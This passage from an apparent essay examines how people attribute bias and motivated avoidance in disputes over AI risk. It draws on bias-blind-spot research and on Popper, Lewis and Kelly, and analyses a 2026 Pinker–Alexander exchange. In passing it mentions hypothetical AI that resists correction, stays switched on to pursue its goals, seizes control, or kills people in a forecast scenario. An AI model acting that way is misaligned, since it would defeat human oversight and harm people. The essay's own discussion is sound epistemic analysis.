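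Pronin (2008), in *How We See Ourselves and How We See Others*, attributes the blind spot to people judging others by their actions but themselves by their own thoughts and intentions. The engineer looks inward, finds a sincere wish to be accurate, and concludes that she is fair. Her colleague sees only that her conclusion protects her job. Looking inward is a poor test of bias because most biases operate without people noticing them. In one study Pronin describes, people choosing a police chief gave more weight to whichever qualification the male candidate had, street experience or formal education. The more objective they thought they had been, the more they had favored him.

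Intelligence does not seem to protect people from the blind spot. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that people who scored higher on measures of cognitive ability and reflective thinking had, if anything, larger blind spots. These people did not generally do better on the study's tests of the biases themselves, so they had little reason for their extra confidence. A magazine article presented the result as evidence that clever people are more biased in general. In a LessWrong discussion, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a reader corrected this, noting that West and his colleagues said most biases are weaker in people with more cognitive ability. The blind spot is an exception, which is a problem for a dispute in which both sides have many clever people.

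### How disagreement turns into an accusation

People also treat disagreement as a sign of bias. In one experiment from Kennedy and Pronin's *When disagreement gets ugly* (2008), described in Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases*, participants read a university president's explanation of her position on affirmative action. The more they disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was. Whether her position was moderate or extreme made no significant difference.

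Another experiment asked participants how they would deal with a US senator who opposed them on an issue they cared about. A psychological profile described the senator either as prone to biased judgment or as fairly objective. Nearly everyone preferred to cooperate, but when the senator seemed biased, that preference was weaker, and participants were more willing to attack the senator's credibility and less willing to listen carefully. Because the researchers chose the profile, it must have caused the difference, but participants only said what they would do. Participants also thought an aggressive opponent was more biased than a cooperative one, and felt more inclined to be aggressive in return. Kennedy and Pronin call this a spiral, in which each side's suspicion provokes behavior that seems to confirm the other's.

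In the dispute over AI, this spiral could make the signs of avoidance unreliable. Anger is already weak evidence, and an accusation can make it worthless. If 80% of avoiders and 80% of reasoned dismissers get angry when accused of hiding from the truth, an observer can't use anger to tell them apart. People may also stop replying to someone who keeps questioning their sincerity, and the accuser can then count their silence as a refusal to engage.

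Fear of the other side may make judgments about its motives harsher. Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, surveyed American Republicans and Democrats about why their parties were in conflict. People who felt more threatened rated the other party more negatively, but did not rate their own any differently. The surveys cannot show that the threat caused the harsher ratings. Still, the perceived threat is unusually large for someone who believes skeptics are helping to bring about human extinction, or for an engineer who thinks alarmists will get her field banned.

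Trying to see the other side's point of view may not help. Pronin cites an experiment in which people competing for limited resources were more selfish after researchers told them to consider their opponents' perspective. They imagined their opponents would be selfish and acted accordingly.

### Diagnoses that cannot fail

Suppose the colleague asks the engineer whether she is avoiding the argument. She says no, and he replies that an avoider would say that. He is right, but someone who was not avoiding it would also say no. If both kinds of skeptic always deny it, her denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change his suspicion.

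If someone denies that she is avoiding the arguments, her denial should slightly lower the suspicion that she is, because some avoiders admit it when asked. If 5% of avoiders and 1% of reasoned dismissers would say yes, a yes would raise a 50% suspicion to 83%, and a no would lower it to 49%.

An observer can also find a sign of motivated avoidance in any skeptic by waiting to see what the skeptic does and then picking the sign that fits, even if each sign is reasonable on its own. If the engineer raises a new objection, the observer can say she is shifting her ground, and if she repeats the old one, that she is failing to update. If she declines a debate, the observer can say she is refusing to engage, and if she accepts and attacks every step, that she is holding the argument to a higher standard.

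Critics have long complained that psychoanalysts can treat a patient's disagreement, as well as his agreement, as confirmation of their interpretation. If a patient denies that he secretly resents his father, for example, the analyst can call the denial resistance, meaning the mind's effort to keep out a painful truth. The philosopher Karl Popper, in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), recalled that the admirers of Marx and Freud he knew in Vienna in 1919 explained disagreement in a similar way. They said that people who disagreed with them could not see the truth because it was against their class interest or because they had untreated repressions.

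Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Freud could say that the first man suffered from repression and that the second had redirected his impulses into something noble. Alfred Adler, who explained behavior by feelings of inferiority, could say that both men needed to prove their courage. Popper argued that a theory gains no support from fitting a case if it would have fitted the opposite case equally well.

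Freud addressed this complaint in his 1937 paper *Constructions in Analysis*, which begins with a critic who compared his method to "heads I win, tails you lose". He replied that analysts should not take a patient's yes at face value either, since patients also agree for bad reasons. He looked for indirect confirmation, such as whether the patient later produced new memories that fitted the interpretation. This is a better answer than Popper's account would suggest, because Freud treated both yes and no as weak evidence and looked for something stronger.

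The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984), argued that Popper was wrong to call Freud's theory untestable. For example, Freud thought repressed homosexuality caused paranoia, which implies that paranoia should become less common where people stop condemning homosexuality. Grünbaum objected instead to the evidence from patients' analysis. A patient can pick up what the analyst expects and produce memories to match, so memories that seem to confirm the analyst's interpretation may come from the analyst too.

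Grünbaum's argument fits the AI dispute better than Popper's does. "She is avoiding the argument" is a testable claim. An experiment like Thaler's, which compares trust in welcome and unwelcome messages, could provide evidence against it for a group of skeptics. The colleague makes a mistake if he won't say beforehand what result would make him less suspicious. Confessions can also be contaminated in the way Grünbaum described. A former skeptic who joins a group that explains skepticism as denial may learn to describe their own past skepticism as denial, whether or not it was.

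### What follows if the diagnosis is right

Even if the colleague somehow proved that the engineer rejects the argument because of her shares, he would have learned nothing about whether advanced AI will resist correction.

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, argued in his 1941 essay *Bulverism* that one must show that a person is wrong before explaining why they went wrong. His invented character Ezekiel Bulver, aged five, hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he need never refute anyone again, because he can assume that his opponents are wrong and go straight to explaining how they became so silly. Lewis thought that many people in the twentieth century argued this way.

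Lewis gives the example of someone who does their accounts and concludes that they have plenty of money. The only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to check the sums, not to study the person's psychology. Psychology matters only if the sums are wrong, when it may help explain the mistake. Lewis also asks people who dismiss beliefs as psychologically tainted whether they mean all beliefs or only some. If all beliefs are tainted, so are theirs, and if only some are, they need ordinary arguments to find out which.

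Philosophers call the more general mistake the genetic fallacy, which is to treat a claim's origin as if it settled whether the claim is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing and imagining a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream was not evidence for the structure, but other chemists could test the idea regardless of where he got it.

The origin of a belief does matter when nothing else supports it. Suppose a hiker thinks a mushroom is safe to eat because a friend told her so, and then learns that the friend was guessing. She has lost her reason for thinking the mushroom is safe, but she hasn't learned that it is poisonous. The engineer would be in the same position if she discovered that she had settled on 1% only because of her shares. She would no longer have a reason to believe 1%, but she wouldn't have gained one to believe her colleague's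 30%.

### When a motive should lower the weight of an opinion

Lewis's advice to check the sums does not help people who can't do them. Most people cannot judge the technical arguments about AI, so they have to rely on what experts think. Like the hiker, they need to know whether an expert's opinion depends on the facts.

Suppose 100 experts are asked whether AI existential risk is substantial, and 60 say no and 40 say yes. A reader then learns that 30 of the 60 work for AI companies and would have said no whatever the evidence. Their answers are not evidence about the risk, so she should ignore them. That leaves 40 yes and 30 no, a 57% majority for yes. She should not count the 30 as yes votes, because she does not know what they would have said without the motive.

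Now suppose she also learns that 20 of the 40 who said yes work for safety organizations and would have said yes whatever the evidence. Excluding them leaves 20 yes and 30 no, so the majority against is back at 60%. If she had investigated only the companies, she would have concluded that informed opinion leaned toward yes.

Motives rarely determine an answer completely. In the next example, which also uses invented numbers, a financial stake makes an expert more likely to call the risk small, but the expert still responds to the facts.

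| Expert | Chance of saying "small" if the risk is small | Chance of saying "small" if it is large | Likelihood ratio of "small", in favor of a small risk | Likelihood ratio of "large", in favor of a large risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 80% | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| Owns shares in an AI company | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 8 |
| Would say "small" regardless | 100% | 100% | 1 | Never says it |

The shareholder's reassurance is much weaker evidence than the independent expert's, but the shareholder's warning is twice as strong. A reader who ignored shareholders altogether would therefore lose some of the best evidence available. The reverse holds for a safety researcher, whose report that a danger turned out to be smaller than expected is especially strong evidence. If an AI company can profit from warnings, as some critics believe, the figures for its shareholders would have to change.

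We cannot tell from a real survey which answers were driven by a motive. In Field's survey, people in industry agreed most that catastrophic risks are overstated, academics a little less and safety researchers far less. Experts therefore look more worried if we ignore industry and less worried if we ignore safety researchers. Ignoring both leaves the academics, who lean slightly towards the skeptics, but some of them also hope for grants or jobs from one side or the other. People also choose employers partly because of what they already believe. A worried person who joins a safety organization may have formed that opinion when they had nothing to gain from it, so a person's job is a poor guide to whether their answer is informative.

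### Why the same grounds often discount oneself

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne defines debunking as rejecting what someone says by attributing a bias to them. He asks how often debunking can justify keeping one's own belief when someone disagrees, and he is much less optimistic about this than most people who do it.

To discount the engineer's opinion as biased, her colleague needs evidence that she is biased about this question and that the bias makes her opinion less reliable. Knowing that engineers can be biased isn't enough. He also needs some reason to think that he is in a better position than she is. If they are equally biased in opposite directions, discounting her opinion doesn't entitle him to keep full confidence in his own.

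The last requirement is the hardest to meet. The colleague could say that he has examined his motives and found them honest, but research on the bias blind spot shows that nearly everyone can say this, including people whose judgment an experimenter has just distorted. He could point to her shares and twenty-year career, but she could point to his friends, his years of public warnings and his job application. He could also say that she must be biased because she is wrong, but that assumes he is right about AI, which is what they are arguing about.

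Thomas Kelly, cited earlier for his defense of scrutinizing unwelcome arguments, takes a different view of this last move in his book *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022). He understands bias as a systematic departure from a standard. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is biased, for example, but nobody can tell that without some idea of what people really weigh. Similarly, whether someone's judgments about AI are biased depends partly on what the correct judgments would be. People who keep rating the danger as high are systematically wrong if it is tiny, while skeptics are systematically wrong if it is large.

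People who see bias in those who disagree with them are not always making a psychological mistake. Someone who is confident about a subject, and sees other people repeatedly err in the same direction, may be rationally committed to thinking those people are biased. On this more charitable reading of Kennedy and Pronin's first experiment, participants who were sure about affirmative action might reasonably have thought that something had distorted the president's judgment. The same reasoning may also explain part of the blind spot, since anyone who thought their own estimate was too high would already have lowered it.

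Kelly's account makes accusations of bias more reasonable but less useful in an argument. The colleague and the engineer can each consistently believe that the other is biased. Neither accusation gives an outsider a new reason to take a side, because each depends on the accuser's opinion about AI. Kelly also argues that a biased person can still have knowledge. A mother who would believe her son was innocent no matter what can still know that he is innocent if she was with him at the time of the crime.

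Evidence of bias is more useful to an outsider when it doesn't depend on the answer. Random assignment provided such evidence in the Stanford experiment, because the researchers knew the scores meant nothing. Without an experiment, an outsider can still go by people's situations instead of their conclusions, for example by giving half weight to anyone whose income or close friendships depend on the answer. That rule would apply to the engineer because of her shares and to her colleague because of his friends, even if both were sure they didn't need it.

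## What do the signs show in the dispute between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander?

Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander argued publicly about AI risk in the autumn of 2026, and both wrote enough for readers to look for all five signs. Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks most stories of AI catastrophe are preposterous. Alexander, the blogger who defended epistemic learned helplessness, has estimated the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Readers can see how the two men argue from their texts, but not what either privately wants to be true.

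### From a book to a challenge

Pinker explained his skepticism in *Enlightenment Now*, his 2018 book about human progress. Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, answered several of its arguments. Pinker worried that AI fears would use up resources, noted that many past predictions had failed, and thought a "drumbeat of doom" would make people neglect problems they could solve. Freitas-Groff replied that the argument about resources assumes the risk isn't serious, because AI deserves money if it is. Failed predictions about other subjects also can't settle whether the risk is serious.

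By June 2022 the argument had turned to what intelligence is. Pinker had been emailing Alexander, Scott Aaronson (a computer scientist) and others about GPT-3, an early language model, and he offered them an essay to publish. Aaronson (2022) posted it with a reply in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to reach a goal in an environment. He argued that a basketball strategy can be clever if the team wants to win and stupid if it wants to lose, so "there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments". He expected better and better gadgets, but no all-purpose superintelligence.

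Aaronson asked Pinker to imagine an AI that says whatever Einstein would have said, but a thousand times faster, so that given the physics of 1904 it would discover special relativity in a few hours. Pinker answered that there are so many possible theories that searching them a thousand times faster would hardly help, and that experiments would still take as long as they do now. Aaronson objected that a copy of Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts, even before it was sped up. This answers the point about searching, but Aaronson had already accepted that the machine would have to wait for experiments.

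On September 20, 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined six days later. Alexander replied on October 6 with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), which argues that each generation of AI is more intelligent than the last, and that nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to stop just short of human level. Pinker answered on November 23 with a far longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). It opens with a passage from "AI 2027", a forecast Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

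Pinker and Alexander may disagree less than their tone suggests. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a satirical scorecard written in Rand's voice, Hollis Robbins notes that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it. By Robbins's account, Pinker thinks AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity protects people, while Alexander expects people to hand over control. If that is right, debating this difference is more promising than debating the meaning of "intelligence".

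### Refusing to engage

Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, gave respectable reasons for refusing. He argued that stage debates reduce a complex issue to two sides, reward "zingers and gotchas", and depend on who is in the audience. He also asked why a bet should depend on an audience's vote rather than on checkable predictions. Alexander agreed that such debates are bad for finding the truth, so this refusal is hard to hold against Pinker.

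Pinker has also argued about AI risk at length in writing. Besides his exchanges with Aaronson and Alexander, he discussed it by email with the writer Richard Hanania, who published the conversation as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. Someone who suspects avoidance would do better to ask which arguments Pinker engages with than whether he engages at all.

In 2022 Pinker criticized people for imagining that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". In a forum discussion of the exchange, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, commenters complained that Pinker seemed unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, an argument that does not assume AI would have such a lust. One recalled that Stuart Russell had already explained the argument to him in a podcast debate. If so, a suspicious reader could say that Pinker kept attacking a weaker argument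 after hearing the stronger one.

A more charitable reader could say that Pinker knew the argument and rejected it. Elsewhere in the exchange he described intelligent behavior as balancing several goals, and he mocked scenarios in which a machine is given a single goal, such as curing cancer. A machine that has to balance many goals might have less reason to seize everything, but this is only a partial answer, because it would still need to stay switched on to achieve any of them. Another forum reader reasonably asked the critics to quote a specific mistake.

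The charitable reading would gain support if Pinker set out Russell's argument without mentioning any desire for power, and then said precisely which step he rejects. Another remark about alpha males would support the suspicious reading. The subject was still current in November 2026, when Pinker appeared on a podcast hosted by Michael Shermer, a fellow skeptic. The description of Shermer's *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026) includes the question of whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power.

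Alexander has not refused to engage either, since he answered Pinker's arguments in writing. Pinker prefers bets on checkable predictions, and agreeing to one would be another way for both men to show that they are willing to be tested. Alexander had already proposed such bets, about what AI would be able to do by 2030, in a 2022 dispute with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Pinker's reasons for avoiding a live debate would not justify turning down a written bet on clear terms, and Alexander would have similar trouble justifying a demand for a live audience.

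### Anger and contempt

Alexander says he is frustrated, calls Pinker's public writing on AI dishonorable, and says it would be satisfying to read Pinker's words back to him on stage and watch him squirm. He jokes that he proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels. Pinker's letter is much warmer, and in it he apologizes for any unintended offense.

Someone who treats anger as a sign of motivated reasoning should therefore suspect Alexander first. He helped write a famous forecast and may dislike seeing a celebrated psychologist dismiss it. But anyone who sincerely thought Pinker was encouraging people to ignore a deadly danger might be just as angry. Alexander also thinks Pinker has insulted people like him. He accuses Pinker of saying, or promoting others who say, that people fear AI because they are male, and that nobody should trust them because they live "unconventional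 lifestyles".

Pinker says this accusation puzzled him, and he distinguishes attacking an idea from attacking a person. Readers can check the posts for personal attacks. If there are any, Alexander's anger has an ordinary cause. If not, he may have misread the posts or been too ready to see an insult in a disagreement.

Pinker was less gentle in a 2023 passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, where he called discussions of the AI threat "unmoored" from psychology, the history of technology and "real AI". The blogger who posted it largely agreed with him but called him harsh. Contempt can hide fear, but a psychologist may also feel it towards people he thinks have ignored psychology. One could distinguish these explanations by looking at how Pinker treats equally speculative claims he would welcome, such as predictions that AI will soon end most disease.

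### Shifting objections

In July 2022 Pinker denied that he was moving the goalposts. He compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone could define and recognize on sight but which are not coherent "in the sense of being physically realizable". Aaronson (2022), in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, called this a big departure, because he had thought Pinker was saying that nobody could recognize superintelligence even if they saw it. Aaronson contrasted a perpetual motion machine, which is impossible although people know what one would be, with a square circle, which doesn't make sense.

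Pinker seems more likely to have used the word "incoherent" loosely than to have changed his position, though a suspicious reader could say that he retreated from a claim about meaning to a claim about physics once Aaronson had described a superintelligence. He had already made both claims in his June essay, where he called general intelligence meaningless and said that no physical system could foresee everything. In February 2023 he made both again within a few sentences, in Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023).

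Pinker's main objection has been stable. The first argument in his September 2026 letter is that intelligence is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that observation and experiment limit the knowledge it can acquire. He said much the same in 2022. Someone who had accused him of shifting his objections could drop that charge and accuse him of failing to update instead, so it matters which charge they made first.

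The difference between the two claims still matters because evidence can refute a claim that something is physically impossible but not a claim that it is meaningless. Aaronson asked whether Pinker thought machines that surpass people at everything important were thousands of years away, or might arrive this century but remain mere tools. If Pinker gave a probability for each possibility, readers could later see whether his view had changed.

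Alexander's reason for wanting a debate may also have shifted. He challenged Pinker to defend his position in public against someone who would push back. When Pinker replied that debates are poor at finding the truth, Alexander agreed and said truth had not been the purpose. This could be a new reason for an old demand, though the original challenge was already about making Pinker answer for his statements, which is a different aim from finding out who is right. If that was Alexander's aim, a thorough written exchange should satisfy most of the demand, and it would be informative if he still insisted on a debate on stage.

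### Uneven scrutiny

Pinker wants people worried about AI to say what they mean by intelligence and how it would work. In Marginal Revolution, he complained that they reason in long chains with "one dubious assumption after another". According to Robbins, Pinker calls Alexander's probabilities "moods with decimal points".

The consistency test checks whether Pinker holds his own predictions to the same standard as the arguments he dismisses. In the Harvard Gazette interview, he said that people will "probably always" have machines that surpass them at some tasks and not others. He also said that fears about technology don't account for the countermeasures people will develop. Neither prediction has a number or a date, and a suspicious reader could call the second a chain of assumptions too, since each countermeasure has to work.

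Pinker could reply that a prediction of more gadgets and safety measures needs less support than a prediction of extinction, because people have already seen plenty of gadgets and safety measures. He named countermeasures such as honor codes and technology for detecting AI-written text. These are sensible answers to the interviewer's question about disinformation and jobs, but they would not stop a machine from taking control. Pinker could show that he applies the same standard to both sides by estimating how likely each safeguard is to work against a machine more capable than its operators, and by accepting the same objections to his estimates that he makes to Alexander's.

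Alexander asks Pinker for a compelling reason to think AI progress will level off at any particular point. He can't say exactly where it will level off either, but says he needs only the claim that AI will eventually pass human intelligence. That claim is enough to answer Pinker's first argument, but it doesn't by itself support a one in five chance of extinction, which also depends on what such machines would do and whether people could stop them. If he asks Pinker for a firm argument that AI will stay limited, he should supply equally firm arguments on those two points.

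They also disagree about what to infer from IQ tests. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Alexander points out that Pinker accepts *g* in humans, and says researchers have found something similar in rats and primates. He adds that the AI models that are best at translation also tend to be best at poetry and forecasting. In the July 2022 exchange, Pinker had compared *g* to a magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a better engine often has better suspension, but the rating doesn't explain how either works or show that anyone can build a "supervehicle".

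Both men can accept that abilities often improve together. They disagree about whether this is evidence about machines far beyond the human range. Before the next major model comes out, each could choose some unrelated tasks and predict which ones the model will do better than earlier models. Alexander's view suggests broad improvement, including at tasks nobody trained it for, while Pinker's suggests gains that depend on how engineers designed and trained it. Someone who accepted the test and then rejected it only after an unwelcome result would be applying a double standard.

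### Failure to update

Alexander's most serious charge is that Pinker has doubted further progress at every stage and kept being wrong. Alexander dates the first such statement to 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022, the question was whether larger models would stop making silly mistakes, such as failing to say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds a third. Pinker answered, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". GPT-4 could do the sum, and by autumn 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

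Alexander's third example comes from the 2023 interview. Pinker had told ChatGPT that Mabel was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., and it could not infer that she was alive at noon. Alexander also quotes Pinker as saying, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

The full sentence continues, "but it will improve", and Pinker was replying to an interviewer who had introduced the word "exponentially". So the interview doesn't support the charge that he thought AI would not get any better. But Pinker did underestimate it. In 2022 he explained his doubts by saying that these models lacked a model of the world, and that huge amounts of training data could at best compensate for this. In 2023 he expected absurd mistakes to become rarer but never disappear. He may still be right about that, but AI's later success at hard reasoning is strong evidence that such mistakes didn't show a low limit on what AI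 could do.

Pinker had partly answered the charge before Alexander made it. In 2022 and 2023 he admitted that language models had proved his intuitions wrong. He also wrote in 2022 that even if later models avoided the mistakes, this would not show that they were approaching general intelligence. He is therefore not breaking a promise by keeping his view, and neither are the skeptics in the 2023 forecasting study who said that solving mathematical problems would barely affect their estimates.

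A suspicious reader could say that Pinker protected his position in advance against anything AI might achieve, while a charitable one could say that his claim follows from his definition of intelligence and that he deserves credit for making it before he knew the results. If he named some abilities that AI does not yet have and said how much each would worry him, later events could help show who is right. He would also have to say how much of his earlier confidence rested on his objection about silly mistakes, because that objection has failed and the confidence based on it should be gone.

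Aaronson was also surprised, but drew a different conclusion. New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) quotes him saying he "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had once thought it stupid to expect human-level AI to emerge from faster computers. He later wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that the least he could do after failing to see as far ahead as others had was update.

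Aaronson's change of mind does not prove that Pinker should have changed his. In the June 2022 exchange, Aaronson compared attitudes to AI with attitudes to Covid-19, when serious people looked for the flaw in an alarming prediction in February 2020 and realized in March that it was right. He thought the February attitude was often better for outsiders, and that a single argument or example could put reasonable people on opposite sides. Pinker refused to compare the growth of intelligence to that of infections because he doesn't think intelligence is a single quantity that can grow that way.

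In his November essay, Pinker turned to Alexander's own record. He noted that "AI 2027", published in April 2025, had given 2027 as the "modal (most likely) year", which was then about six weeks away. He added that its median forecasts were "somewhat longer".

The qualification matters because even the most likely year for an event can be an unlikely one. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027 and a smaller chance in every other year, 2027 is the most likely year, but the forecaster still thinks there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen then. If 2027 passes without the event, the forecaster should become somewhat less confident in early dates, but the forecast has not failed. The passage that Pinker quotes also sets the killing of humanity in mid-2030, so humanity's survival through 2027 would not refute that part of the scenario.

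Anyone who suspects Alexander of motivated reasoning could check whether he treats an uneventful 2027 as evidence against his view. His defenders could point out that two of his co-authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have already moved their dates both earlier and later. The best evidence would be for Alexander to state, before the year ends, how much his estimate should fall if nothing dramatic happens.

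### Counting the signs together

The person who shows more of the signs is not necessarily the one avoiding the argument, because a single sincere belief can produce all five. A person who thinks "superintelligence" is a confused idea may decline to debate it, grow irritated with people who keep raising it, look hard for flaws in their arguments, express the same objection in several ways, and be unmoved by a new model. Suppose a commentator shows all five signs, and each is 1.5 times as likely from someone who is avoiding the argument as from someone who isn't. If the signs were independent, they would raise a 50% suspicion to 88%. In the extreme case, where one belief explains all five, they count as only one sign, and the suspicion should rise only to 60%.

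A sincere belief that AI has a one in four chance of killing everyone can likewise explain anger at skeptics, impatience with reassuring arguments and a refusal to be comforted by each year that passes safely.

Behavior is more informative when the person's stated belief doesn't explain it. For example, doubts about general intelligence don't explain why a skeptic would describe Russell's argument as a story about machines that lust for power, and a belief that AI is dangerous doesn't explain why a concerned writer would end a quotation just before the words "but it will improve". Carelessness could explain either mistake once, but it is a much less plausible explanation if the person repeats the mistake after being corrected.
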